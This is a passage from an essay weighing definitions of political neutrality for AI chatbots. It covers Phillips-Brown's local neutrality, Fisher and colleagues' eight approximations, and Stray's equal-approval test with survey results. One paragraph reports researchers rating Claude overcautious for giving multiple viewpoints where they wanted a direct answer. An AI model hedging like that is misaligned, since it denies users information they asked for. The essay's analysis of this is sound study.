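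Claims 1 and 2 still hold, because someone's values have to decide whatever an aim leaves open. Phillips-Brown also supports much of claim 3, because he thinks technology companies use neutrality to deflect criticism. These companies could fall back on what he calls local neutrality, for example by keeping political values out of search results. Local neutrality is possible, but a search engine that ignores politics may still hurt a little-known party by ranking well-known subjects higher.

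Whether a critic should prefer local neutrality to open partisanship depends partly on the market. Phillips-Brown imagines about forty search engines, each with less than 3 per cent of users, and suggests that one of them could fairly favour its own products if it told people. Google's dominance makes the same conduct unfair. By similar reasoning, a critic could accept a small, openly conservative chatbot but object to an equally partisan one that nearly everyone has to use. She would then also have to object to a dominant chatbot that shared her politics.

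### Eight approximations

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that nobody can fully achieve it. The ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance, a moderate view is still a view, and doing nothing helps whoever is stronger. They add that outsiders can't fully know a developer's intentions, but this shows only that impartiality in aim is hard to verify. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it:

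| Approximation | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer. | People may miss information they need, such as their rights. |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts instead of an answer. | The choice of facts can suggest a view. |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view. | Somebody has to decide what is reasonable. |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased. | The answer may still sway people. |
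| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike. | It ignores individual needs. |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's bias. | It may reinforce that bias. |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases. | The biases remain. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different biases coexist. | Some groups can't afford to build one. |

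Some of these conflict. A model that treats all users alike can't also mirror each one, so no single scale can rank models by how neutral they are. Dai and Xiao (2025) welcome this type of conflict in *Embracing Contradiction*. They want developers to keep several incompatible measures because each preserves a different moral outlook, but they deny that this makes all values equally valid. This is sensible advice for evaluating a model, but the model can give only one answer when the mother asks her question, so somebody has to decide which measure matters most.

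The developers' values also affect where they apply each technique. Fisher and colleagues sorted questions into types and chose the response they wanted for each, a choice they describe as subjective. They then tested the now-old models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. On questions of political opinion, they wanted several viewpoints, which GPT-4o gave 99.3 per cent of the time, while R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21 per cent of its answers. On questions based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, they wanted a direct answer. They regarded Claude as overcautious because it presented several viewpoints on 68.8 per cent of these questions, though a government that rejects the declaration would have preferred those answers.

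GPT-4o came closest overall to what they wanted, but it also classified the answers. When two people checked a small sample, agreement was 75 per cent, so small differences between the models mean little.

Claims 1 and 2 clearly apply to all eight approximations, and Fisher and colleagues would agree. Claim 3 is a fair objection to reflective neutrality, because a company could call its chatbot neutral even though the chatbot tells all its users what they already think. The approximations don't give a critic a general reason to reject open partisanship, because some of them are forms of it. For example, a market of chatbots that openly disclose their politics would satisfy system transparency and neutrality through diversity.

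### Equal approval from both sides

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a single test of neutrality. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, published his essay. He starts from Wikipedia's policy that the parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views fairly. For a controversial question, he would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. Under his standard, which he calls maximum equal approval, the best answer is the one that both sides approve of equally and at the highest level possible.

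Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the test formally. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval. If three answers score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4), the third drops out because both sides prefer the second, and the second wins because its gap is zero.

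They tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues. Participants stated their position on an issue, then rated an AI's answer to a question about it. Some answers were a model's usual response, some argued for one side, and some gave each side a paragraph. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The two-sided answers averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, about 0.06 lower than each group rated answers that took its own side. GPT-5.4's usual answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives.

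These scores are averages, not percentages of people who approved. A score of 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means agreeing. So the two-sided answers were acceptable to both groups rather than popular. Approval also differs from Stray's original question, which was only whether an answer fairly included a person's view. But the researchers also asked about fairness and inclusion, and the ratings were closely correlated.

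Some people objected to hearing the other side. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when the answer included both sides, and one participant wrote that the question of school vouchers didn't have two sides. Stray replies that the test assumes only that people who hold opposing views deserve equal respect, not that their views are equally good. He also says AI systems can't and shouldn't be value-free. So he accepts claim 1, and his test rests on a moral premise very close to Benhabib's.

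Claim 2 applies mainly to the choice of sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, but he thinks a survey may only handle three to five groups, so somebody has to pick them. A group that hasn't yet worked out what is wrong with its situation won't appear as a side, so the test can miss a standpoint that people are still struggling to achieve. Stray also concedes that treating sides alike can be unjust when one has much more power. If a company ignored these limits and advertised its model simply as neutral, claim 3 would apply.

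One alternative is to let experts define neutrality. *NewsBench* (2026) tests AI answers about the news against rules that experts drew from journalism, government and political institutions, and it doesn't claim that these are the only or best rules. Experts can notice a misleading omission that both sides would miss, but a critic who distrusts those institutions has less reason to trust the experts' judgment than the judgment of people on her own side.

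Equal approval gives many critics a reason to prefer it to open partisanship, at least for the chatbots that most people use. Each side counts equally regardless of its size, so a majority can't outvote a minority. The power to make a widely used chatbot partisan belongs to companies and governments, which may well choose politics that the critic opposes. If she thinks they shouldn't use that power to promote their own outlook, she has reason to want the same limit on her allies. Stray and colleagues say that not every AI needs to be neutral, so they don't ask her to give up advocacy.

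But the test applies to what a chatbot says about a dispute, and sometimes the chatbot also has to act. It could summarize the case for and against secret monitoring for the mother in a way that both parents and teenagers think is fair. If she then asks it to install monitoring software on her son's phone, it has to help her or refuse.
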